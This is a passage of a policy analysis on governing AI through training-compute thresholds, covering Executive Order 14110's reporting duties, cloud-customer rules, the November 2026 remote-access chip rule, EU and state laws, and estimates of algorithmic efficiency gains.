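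The duties on cloud companies rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a letter notifying Congress, relies on an existing emergency, which President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks from abroad. These limits are why the order describes the models by their usefulness for cyberattacks and does not ask cloud companies to report on their American customers.

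A cloud company that concealed a foreign customer's training run also risked far more money than a developer that concealed its own. Under the Defense Production Act, which applied to the developer, wilfully withholding information carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. Under the emergency powers act, which applied to the cloud company, a violation can bring a civil penalty of twice the value of the transaction. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million to rent at the price used earlier, so the penalty could be about $280 million.

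### Reports without a veto

Section 4.2 did not allow the department to refuse or stop a training run because of its size or dangers. A developer that reported that its model gave testers real help with a biological weapon would have met its duty under the section and could still have released the model. The licences that Altman and Smith had proposed five months earlier would have allowed an agency to refuse permission.

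Officials who learned of a danger from a report would have needed some other power to act on it. Such powers exist, as the suspension of Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed. A report would at least have told officials that a model existed and what its developer had found, before the public knew of it. The information was confidential by law unless the president decided that withholding it would harm national defence, so neither the public nor rival developers would normally have learned what a company had reported, or whether it had reported at all.

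### How the numbers compared with real models

Neither the order nor the proposal of September 2024 gives a reason for choosing 10^26 or 10^20, but the proposal says, citing Epoch AI, that 10^26 exceeded "all or virtually all models in use" at the time. That threshold was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, the largest known training run when Biden signed the order. The drafters probably wanted to cover the next generation of models without burdening companies for the ones they were already selling. Egan and Heim had suggested an initial threshold close to GPT-4's compute.

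At the six-month doubling time that Sastry and colleagues reported, the largest training run would have grown from GPT-4's size to the threshold of 10^26 operations in about 14 months, by May 2024. Developers took somewhat longer; Meta's largest Llama 3 model, published in July 2024, reached 38 per cent of the threshold.

No model released while the order was in force is publicly known to have exceeded 10^26 operations, but at least one training run in that period probably did. xAI released Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, four weeks after the revocation, and Epoch AI has estimated its training compute at several times 10^26. The estimate is plausible, since 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak would perform 3.5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Musk had said in early January that the main phase of training was complete. The order covered planned and current training as well as finished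 models, so xAI probably had training to report before the order was revoked on 20 January. It is not publicly known whether xAI reported it.

### The January 2024 proposal on cloud customers

The department published its draft rule for cloud companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on 29 January 2024. The rule combines Biden's order with one that Trump had signed on 19 January 2021. Trump's order was about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and switch to others before investigators can identify them. It called for identity checks on foreign customers of every size.

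Most of the rule had little to do with AI. A provider would have to collect a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses, and verify the identities of the customer and its beneficial owners. The rule would also cover free trials and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their readers. The bureau had already dropped the idea of checking national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that this would be too burdensome.

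The section on training was much shorter. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, reproduces the text. A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign customer training a covered model. In one of the rule's examples, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in cloud credits. It would have to report the deal if it had reason to believe that the developer would use the credits to train a covered model. Another example is a training run that starts below the technical conditions and later turns out to meet them. A provider with an approved programme against abuse could be exempted from the identity checks but would still have to file these reports.

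Customers would usually make a deal before starting the training it covered, so officials might have learned of a run before it began. A reseller's report would take longer to reach them, because the American provider had up to 30 days after the transaction to forward it. By then, a customer using a cluster at the threshold could have finished training.

The rule left the compute threshold for a later notice, so companies had to comment without knowing which models it would cover. It did let the department bar a particular foreigner, or foreigners in a particular country, from opening or keeping accounts if they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks. Baker Botts (2024), a law firm, warned providers of substantial civil and criminal penalties. A foreign company with no record of cyberattacks could still train a model of any size as long as its provider reported it.

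### Objections from cloud companies and researchers

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also wanted providers to be able to rely on customers' own certifications about the models they were training. A provider would meet its obligation by asking each customer whether its model was covered and being told that it was not. Providers had good reason to ask for this, because they do not normally see what a customer is training. Yet under the rule they would "know" about a covered run if they were aware of a high probability of one, or had deliberately avoided finding out. But a customer with something to hide would sign a false certification. A better compromise would have let providers trust a certification unless their billing records contradicted it. For example, a provider should question a customer that certifies a small model but rents 60,000 chips for two months.

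ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supports the goal of keeping foreign attackers off American servers but predicts that the rule would be ineffective. When the department first asked for views on identity checks in 2021, some commenters also said the checks would be ineffective because skilled hackers know how to get past them. This objection, like the coalition's similar one, applies more strongly to the identity checks than to the training reports, since a very large customer is harder to disguise than a hacker.

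Feldgoise and Dohmen took nearly the opposite view in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*. The two researchers, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the identity checks an important step despite their limitations. But they urged the bureau to delay the reports on AI training until it had persuaded allied countries to adopt matching rules. Otherwise, customers might move to providers abroad, a risk Egan and Heim had conceded about their own scheme. The size of that risk depended on how many foreign companies could supply a cluster of 100,000 chips. In 2024 very few could, so waiting for the allies would have meant going without reports on the largest foreign runs when those customers had few alternatives.

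### The September 2024 proposal on regular reports

The department had used the Defense Production Act without waiting for a new regulation. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, it sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The 11 September proposal would have replaced this single survey with quarterly reports.

A company would email the department by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any training run above 10^26 operations and any cluster above 10^20 operations per second that it planned for the next six months. The department would reply with questions on the topics in Biden's order, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After reporting something, the company would have to report again or confirm that it had nothing new in each of the next seven quarters. Because the notices covered plans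 for the next six months, officials would normally learn of a 29-day run before it started, unless the company decided on it at short notice.

The duty applied to American citizens, permanent residents and organisations, and to anyone located in the United States. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. This range is strangely wide given that the bureau had surveyed the industry eight months earlier, though it may have kept the figure vague to protect confidential answers. It estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. This work would cost very little compared with a reportable training run, and it is far less than the work of the 20 specialists assumed earlier for a licence.

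The proposal also defined a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, the convention behind the six-operations rule used to estimate training compute. It excluded the extra speed that chips gain by skipping zeros, but still did not specify a number format. It raised the minimum speed of the links in a cluster from 100 to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. Under the original order, an owner could have avoided reporting 120,000 chips by dividing them between two data centres. The proposal left biological models for a separate survey.

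The proposal may have opened a gap in reporting by changing which operations counted. Biden's order counted all the operations used to train a model, whereas the proposal counted those in a "training run", which it defined as any process by which a model learns. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for the first phase of training and 3 × 10^25 for later reinforcement learning, the model's total of 1.2 × 10^26 would have been reportable under the order. Under the proposal, the developer could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

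The Future of Life Institute thought the proposal did not go far enough. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked for broader quarterly reports that would describe companies' tests and safety practices more accurately, a confidential channel through which employees could contact the government, and a registry of chips to track large concentrations of hardware. The first two suggestions address the department's reliance on what companies chose to report. The Defense Production Act would have allowed it to inspect their premises, but an employee might know of a test result that the company had left out. A registry would have helped to find clusters whose owners never reported them.

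### Revocation

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order. Trump did so through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service. In its last days, the Biden administration had used a compute threshold again in an export rule. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025.

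Neither of the 2024 proposals became final. *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, from the technology regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, still lists the department as processing comments on the cloud rule and has had no new entry since the comment period closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* lists the quarterly reporting requirement as proposed and not enacted.

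The quarterly reports depended on Biden's order alone, but the identity checks in the cloud rule also depended on Trump's order of January 2021, which he did not revoke. The department could still finish that half of the rule, though it would need new instructions from the president to complete the half about AI training. Any president who wants to restore the reports could still use the Defense Production Act and the emergency powers act.

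### Compute thresholds in law in 2026

Three other laws have kept compute thresholds. The EU's AI Act sets the lowest. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite its size, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that it considers dangerous.

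These duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, and closes the gap in the September 2024 proposal by stating that later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December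 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same compute threshold and, after amendments, the same revenue test.

| | Compute threshold | What the developer must do | Can officials take a model off the market? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, revoked | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | Report training, security and test results confidentially to the Commerce Department | No |
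| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Yes |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a safety plan if large, report critical incidents, usually within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | Publish a safety plan if large, report incidents within 72 hours | No |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so many more models exceed it. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10^25 operations, while very few had reached 10^26. The EU can use a lower threshold because a developer can contest the presumption. The states have no such procedure and instead use revenue to spare small companies.

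Under Executive Order 14110, developers were supposed to report on large models to federal officials in confidence, whereas California makes developers publish their safety plans, so outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it does. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is far below European penalties and less than 1 per cent of the cost of renting the computing power for a training run at the state's threshold.

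All three laws regulate developers, and none includes the order's other two reporting requirements, under which owners would report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second and cloud companies would report foreign training runs. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips covers only customers with parent companies in China or certain other countries, so a cloud company can supply a French or Japanese developer with enough chips for a training run of 10^26 operations without reporting it to the US government.

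## Renting restricted chips through the cloud: from the 2023 bill to the 2026 rule

The American chip controls of October 2022 required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, but not to rent them to a Chinese customer over the internet. A developer in Shanghai that could not buy an H100 could lawfully use thousands of them in a data centre in Singapore or Malaysia. In July 2023, Representative Jeff Jackson proposed a bill to close this gap, and the Commerce Department closed most of it with a rule in November 2026.

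The gap came from an old interpretation of the word "export". In January 2009 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing capacity over a network was not subject to the export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. BIS took the same view of software on an American server, as long as foreign users could not download it.

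That reading suits rules meant to keep certain parties from obtaining equipment. But a company can train a model on rented chips, download the weights when the rental ends, and have the same model it would have had if it owned the chips. Location checks don't help either, because the rented chips stay where their buyer said they would be.

### Jackson's bill and the rules of October 2023

Jackson, a Democrat from North Carolina, called his bill the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required the Commerce Department to bar Americans and American companies from helping organisations in China or Macau use controlled AI chips remotely. The bill lapsed in January 2025 without passing Congress.

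If the US had banned American providers from renting restricted chips to Chinese customers, a customer turned away by Amazon could have rented the same Nvidia chips from a cloud company in Southeast Asia, since companies there could buy them.

On 17 October 2023 the department tightened its controls on sales instead. The 2022 rules had covered chips that both computed fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, and Nvidia had responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the computing speed but had slower links. The new rules dropped the test of link speed and so covered both chips. They also required a licence to sell to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were delivered, which stopped Chinese companies from buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and make advanced chips. Renting the chips remained legal, but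 BIS asked the public how it should respond to the practice.

### Denying access or watching it

The case for a ban is that if the United States considers a developer too dangerous to sell chips to, it makes little sense to let that developer rent them. A ban also spares the provider from working out what its customer is doing.

In December, Heim and Egan (2023) answered the department's request with *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, which opposed a blanket ban, at least for now. They argued that rental gives a government more control than a sale. When a chip is sold, officials can control only where it goes first. They cannot stop the buyer from passing it on, see what it runs, or get it back. But a cloud company can measure a customer's use and end the service at any moment.

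They therefore repeated their call for identity checks and for refusing the largest jobs to companies on the Entity List, now with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Other Chinese customers could go on renting until the United States found that the next generation of models was dangerous. For smaller customers, the department would collect figures on how much computing American providers sold to each region every six months. A jump in small Chinese orders might mean that a developer was splitting up a large training run, or that it was sending minor jobs abroad to free its own chips for training.

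Hanna Dohmen, Jacob Feldgoise and two colleagues had also favoured monitored access earlier in 2023. Heim and Egan favoured it partly because they feared that a ban would send customers to foreign providers and give China another reason to develop its own chips.

Access to cloud chips "can be restricted or shut off at any stage", but a customer who has finished training a model keeps it after losing access. A customer with 20,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of peak could match the estimated training compute of GPT-4 in 29 days, so closing the account on day 30 would be too late. Monitoring such a run works only if the provider or the government acts within those few weeks. Cutting off access does more damage to a company that is serving a model to the public, since it needs computing power every day.

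The proposal also relied on Executive Order 14110, which Heim and Egan expected to warn the US government early about new dangers and lead to identity checks on foreign cloud customers. For nearly two years after Trump revoked the order, Chinese companies rented chips without a ban or the monitoring that was meant to make a ban unnecessary.

### What Chinese companies rented

The public evidence consists of individual cases, mostly uncovered by journalists, and the early ones are small. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek, a Chinese speech-recognition company on the Entity List, was renting Nvidia's A100 chips. In August 2024 Reuters found in public tender documents that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted chips or AI services through foreign clouds. One of them, Shenzhen University, had spent about $28,000 on an Amazon account. At $2 per chip-hour,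 that would buy 14,000 hours on an H100, or roughly 2 × 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. If all Chinese rental had been this small, Heim and Egan would clearly have been right to leave it alone.

Later cases were much larger. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had gained access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in a data centre in Jakarta. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, so at 40 per cent of peak they would together perform 10^25 operations in 50 days.

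The largest case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in the region. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Megaspeed made deals worth $12 billion with Nvidia. At $40,000 a chip, that would buy 300,000 chips, though some of the money presumably paid for other equipment. The figure is also a poor measure of rental because US officials suspect Megaspeed of smuggling some of the chips into China.

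There were earlier signs of unusual activity in Singapore. Heim and Egan noted in 2023 that Singapore had accounted for 15 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in the most recent quarter. That figure is based on where Nvidia sent its invoices, which is often not where the chips end up.

This evidence doesn't give a total, so the six-monthly count that Heim and Egan proposed would have been very useful. It still shows that by 2025 some Chinese companies could rent clusters big enough for serious training. It also undermines an assumption behind monitored rental, that the companies renting out the chips are American. American officials can order Amazon to hand over records or close an account, but the chips in Jakarta belonged to an Indonesian company and Megaspeed is Singaporean. Identity checks by American cloud companies would have missed both, as would Jackson's bill unless an American company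 was also involved.

### Rules that did not last

On 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with broad exceptions for about 18 close allies. Most other countries would have had a quota equivalent to about 50,000 H100s each up to 2027, and countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred from buying them. The rule also required licences for exporting the weights of the largest closed models. It dealt with rental mostly by limiting how many chips could be exported to countries where Chinese customers might rent them.

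The Semiconductor Industry Association objected that BIS had promised to address only the starkest risks but had then imposed licences and quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The complaint was fair, because a quota on Malaysia restricts a Malaysian bank as much as a company that rents to Chinese laboratories. In May 2025, after protests from the industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it.

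BIS issued a policy statement on the same day, and for the next eighteen months this was the main restriction on rental. An exporter might need a licence if it knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese companies, and that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The condition about purpose made the restriction very narrow, because the same general-purpose model can write advertisements and help plan a cyberattack, and a cloud company that does not look at its customers' code cannot tell what they intend.

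Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let the Commerce Department control remote access. It is milder than Jackson's bill because it would not itself ban any rentals, but a later administration could use it to ban many. Lawler told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but the Senate had still not passed it by November. In March the department withdrew a draft rule on chip exports before publishing it, and in June another bill on cloud access followed, the Cloud Security Act.

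Meanwhile the government had relaxed its controls on sales. In January 2026, BIS (2026) began to consider applications to sell chips to China case by case, provided the chips were below certain limits on speed and memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has more memory than the H100 but calculates at the same speed, is below those limits. For most of 2026, therefore, a Chinese company that wanted H200s in Shanghai needed its supplier to get a licence, but it could usually rent them in Malaysia without a licence.

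### The interim rule of November 2026

The Megaspeed case made the gap an urgent political issue. The Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024, and Nvidia had put it on a "no sell" list in June 2025. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the same week, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive.

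On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release, according to BIS (2026). *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen BIS issue a rule it did not write. Commerce used its powers under the 2018 act to skip the usual advance comment period. The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

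BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to export advanced AI chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country if it knows that they are for a data centre that will give certain customers a "significant" amount of computing power. The rule restricts the supply of chips to a data centre according to whom the data centre serves, rather than redefining rental as an export. The administration could therefore act without waiting for Lawler's bill. The rule also affects foreign cloud companies, whereas identity checks on American providers would not.

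The customers in question are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. There are more than 20 such places, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The locations of the data centre and the customer's staff make no difference. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore counts as Chinese, but a French company's Shanghai office does not.

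According to Morrison Foerster, the rule covers advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. Many export rules exempt a foreign-made product if only a small part of its value is American. This rule has no such exemption, so it still covers Nvidia's chips when they are mounted in a Taiwanese server.

### How much computing is significant

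The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that export rules use to compare chips with different number formats:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits in the number format

one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

threshold in H100s: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

A Blackwell chip like those in Jakarta scores about 40,000, so 300 of them reach the threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 would total nearly eight times the threshold.

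This threshold is low by the standards of the 2023 proposals. At 16-bit precision it is 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second, less than a hundredth of the cluster size that Executive Order 14110 required owners to report. Heim and Egan proposed starting customer checks at 10^26 operations, which would take 760 H100s more than ten years. The rule therefore restricts Chinese companies at levels of computing power well below the frontier.

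Even so, the threshold limits only the speed of the computing, not how long a customer can rent it. A company that rented 700 H100s for a year would stay below the threshold and get 6.1 million chip-hours. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model in 2024, on H800s that calculate as fast as H100s. A patient developer could therefore train a model of that size without its provider needing a licence, and would need less computing now that algorithms have improved.

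A customer might also spread its rental over several sites. The rule adds together data centres that are "linked", meaning that they share resources and balance work as a single system. A provider could hardly train one model across three sites without linking them. If a customer rented 700 chips at each of three unconnected data centres, for separate models or for serving users, the sites would probably not count as linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and the method of adding up sites, and suggests that operators consider keeping capacity for Chinese customers separate.

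### What data centres must check

Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including whether they are directly or indirectly owned or controlled from the listed countries. The rule also covers indirect access, so a data centre that rents to a reseller must find out who the reseller's customers are. In effect, the rule imposes a version of Egan and Heim's identity checks on foreign providers and enforces it through the supply of American chips.

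The duty continues after delivery. Suppose a Thai operator buys 5,000 chips for local customers and two years later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese laboratory. The operator would need a licence for this change of use, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American company.

Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions". A provider that ignored the deadline would keep its machines but might be unable to buy the next generation, the same pressure Suleyman wanted to put on AI developers in 2023. This threat should work on a cloud company that wants to stay competitive for years, but a shell company set up to fill one data centre and rent it out until the chips are obsolete has much less to lose.

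According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable assertions" about the legality of past rentals. Providers could rely on BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, so any attempt to punish them for earlier contracts would probably lead to litigation.

BIS will review licence applications case by case, so it could approve a rental on condition that the provider reports the customer's usage or stops the service on request. Such licences would bring the rule close to the monitored rental that Heim and Egan wanted. If BIS refuses nearly every application, the rule will work like Jackson's ban, but with a size threshold and a much wider reach.

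### The recommender exception and the gap at home

The licence requirement for data centres does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show each user. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exception matters a great deal to Chinese companies with shoppers and viewers abroad, such as ByteDance, the creator of TikTok.

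It will also be hard to police. ByteDance develops language models as well as recommender systems, and both run on the same chips. A customer could rent 5,000 chips for recommendations and train a language model on them at night, when fewer people are watching videos. The provider might notice the change in network traffic if it looked, but it has no commercial reason to question a customer who pays on time. This part of the rule depends on what the customer is computing, while the rest depends on who owns the customer, which a provider can investigate from company records.

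Data centres inside the United States are another gap. The rule applies to exports, re-exports and transfers abroad, so it does not cover a chip that Nvidia delivers to Virginia. The operator of a data centre there appears to be as free as before to rent that chip to a Chinese company. The identity checks that BIS proposed in January 2024 would have covered the rental. American officials can investigate a provider in Virginia more easily than one in Johor, but they would first need a reason to investigate. The rule also does not stop a Chinese developer from copying an American model through its outputs, which requires only a customer account.

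### Five countries and their neighbours

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the customers there are. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries.

Chips for companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, provided the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the country licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. Both would still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The exemption gives American cloud companies an advantage and moves computing to providers that American officials can question directly. Heim and Egan had also wanted to keep customers with such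 providers, but by making the providers attractive rather than by delaying their rivals.

Listing only five countries gives smugglers and Chinese customers a reason to try others. To deter this, BIS threatens import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules for any country that tolerates evasion. Egan and Heim had reserved a similar threat as a last resort if diplomacy failed.

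The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in the restricted countries to have advanced chips made at foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

### Reactions from Nvidia, Congress and China

Nvidia began pressuring its customers shortly before the government did. Udinmwen (2026) reported on 7 November, in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, that the company had told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China. The article quotes a prediction that this would "definitely hurt business", which suggests that some providers depended heavily on Chinese customers.

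Nvidia's condition is a weak limit on computing power. A provider with revenue of $1 billion could still take $490 million a year from Chinese customers. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 28,000 H100s around the clock, 37 times the government's threshold. A large provider could easily meet the condition and still supply a frontier-scale cluster, while a small one with 500 chips and mostly Chinese customers would fail it. The government's test is a better limit because it is based on the computing itself.

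John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that America's most advanced AI chips "are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This is broadly true of Blackwell chips, but the US government had been considering applications to sell H200s to China since January.

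The department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) reported that he was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen that Thursday. Asked about the dispute between the two departments, Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

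China objected the next day. Its foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning that the United States was applying its law to dealings between other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The description of the law's reach is accurate, since the rule can require a Malaysian company to get American permission before it rents chips to a Chinese one. The commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

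## Does capability still follow training compute, and can large training be seen?

Nearly all the proposals of 2023 identify dangerous AI by the computing power used to train it. This makes sense only if the most dangerous models are among those that take the most compute to train, and someone other than the developer can tell when training on that scale is happening. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets similar conditions for the treaty that MIRI drafted in 2025. Advanced models must need large, monitored clusters, and models that can be trained below the threshold must not be dangerous. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of stopping AI development, but most of the paper is about how they could lose it.

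### What the scaling laws established

In 2023 there was good evidence that more compute made better models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had trained language models of many sizes in 2020 and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. When neither model size nor data held the model back, the loss fell along a smooth curve:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute cut a model's loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by about 11 per cent. Developers could therefore use small training runs to forecast how well a huge model would predict text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that most large models had too many weights for the amount of text they learned from. Their Chinchilla model, with 70 billion weights, outperformed a model four times its size that was trained with about the same compute.

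Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish performance, such as loss, from capabilities, such as solving coding problems. Performance improves steadily, but capabilities may appear abruptly. Regulators could tell from the scaling laws that a larger run would produce a better predictor of text, but not how large a run it would take to produce a model that could help design a pathogen.

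A scaling law describes one set of methods applied to one kind of data. It is a poor guide to the capability of models built with different methods or years apart, but a legal threshold has to cover all of these models for as long as it is in force.

### How fast the requirement falls

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months, the time it takes to fall from one amount to another is:

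months = h × log2(old requirement ÷ new requirement)

The compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold after about 3.3 halvings. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) cites, for comparison, a 2024 estimate of eight months for the halving time. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations would take 10^25 after about 27 months. The newest estimate, a halving time of 4.5 months used in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), shortens the wait to 15 months.

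Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls tenfold each year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a lower range of twofold to sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests that the fall might be sixtyfold, based on the least compute anyone has used to reach each level of capability.

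Most of these figures come from comparing finished models, which is hard because tests go out of date quickly. Every old model scores near zero on a test difficult enough for GPT-5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability and the test's difficulty, and fits both to 1,324 results. Models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that share tests with them. The paper's main method estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year.

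| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | From 10^26 to 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 estimate, language models | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 27 months |
| Ho and colleagues, main method | 6-fold | 4.6 months | 15 months |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 6.3-fold | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| MIRI, high estimate | 60-fold | 2 months | 7 months |

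None of these numbers is very reliable. Epoch AI notes that developers rarely disclose their training compute and may tune models to do well on popular tests, and that the statistical models assume every laboratory has equally good methods at any given time. One critic calculated that, because of this last assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

Efficiency savings may be greatest for developers who train at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the LSTM, an older kind of neural network, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating that trend to 10^23 operations gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. They conclude that the Transformer and the Chinchilla recipe could account for most of the progress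 between 2017 and 2023, and that both help most at large scale. Measured efficiency may therefore have risen so fast partly because developers were training ever larger models.

If these findings are right, a group with a few hundred chips gains much less from new algorithms than the headline rates suggest. Epoch AI calculates from them that algorithmic efficiency improves 2.23-fold a year at 10^23 operations. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability takes almost three years to fall tenfold. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so this figure is an extrapolation across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also did not test better data or improvements made after the main training.

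The difference between these rates matters most for a rule meant to last. At the newest halving time, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^22 in about five years, few enough for a single H100. At 2.23-fold a year, the same reduction would take eleven and a half years. Barnett expects compute-based governance to become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model.

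### Who reaches a new capability first

Cheaper training does not only help newcomers. Pilz and colleagues describe the performance a developer gets for its money as the result of two conversions:

performance = algorithmic efficiency (operations), where operations = hardware price performance (dollars)

Over time, a dollar buys more computing operations, and better algorithms get more performance from each operation. One result, called the access effect, is that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance falls, so more people can afford it. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other result, called the performance effect, is that a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

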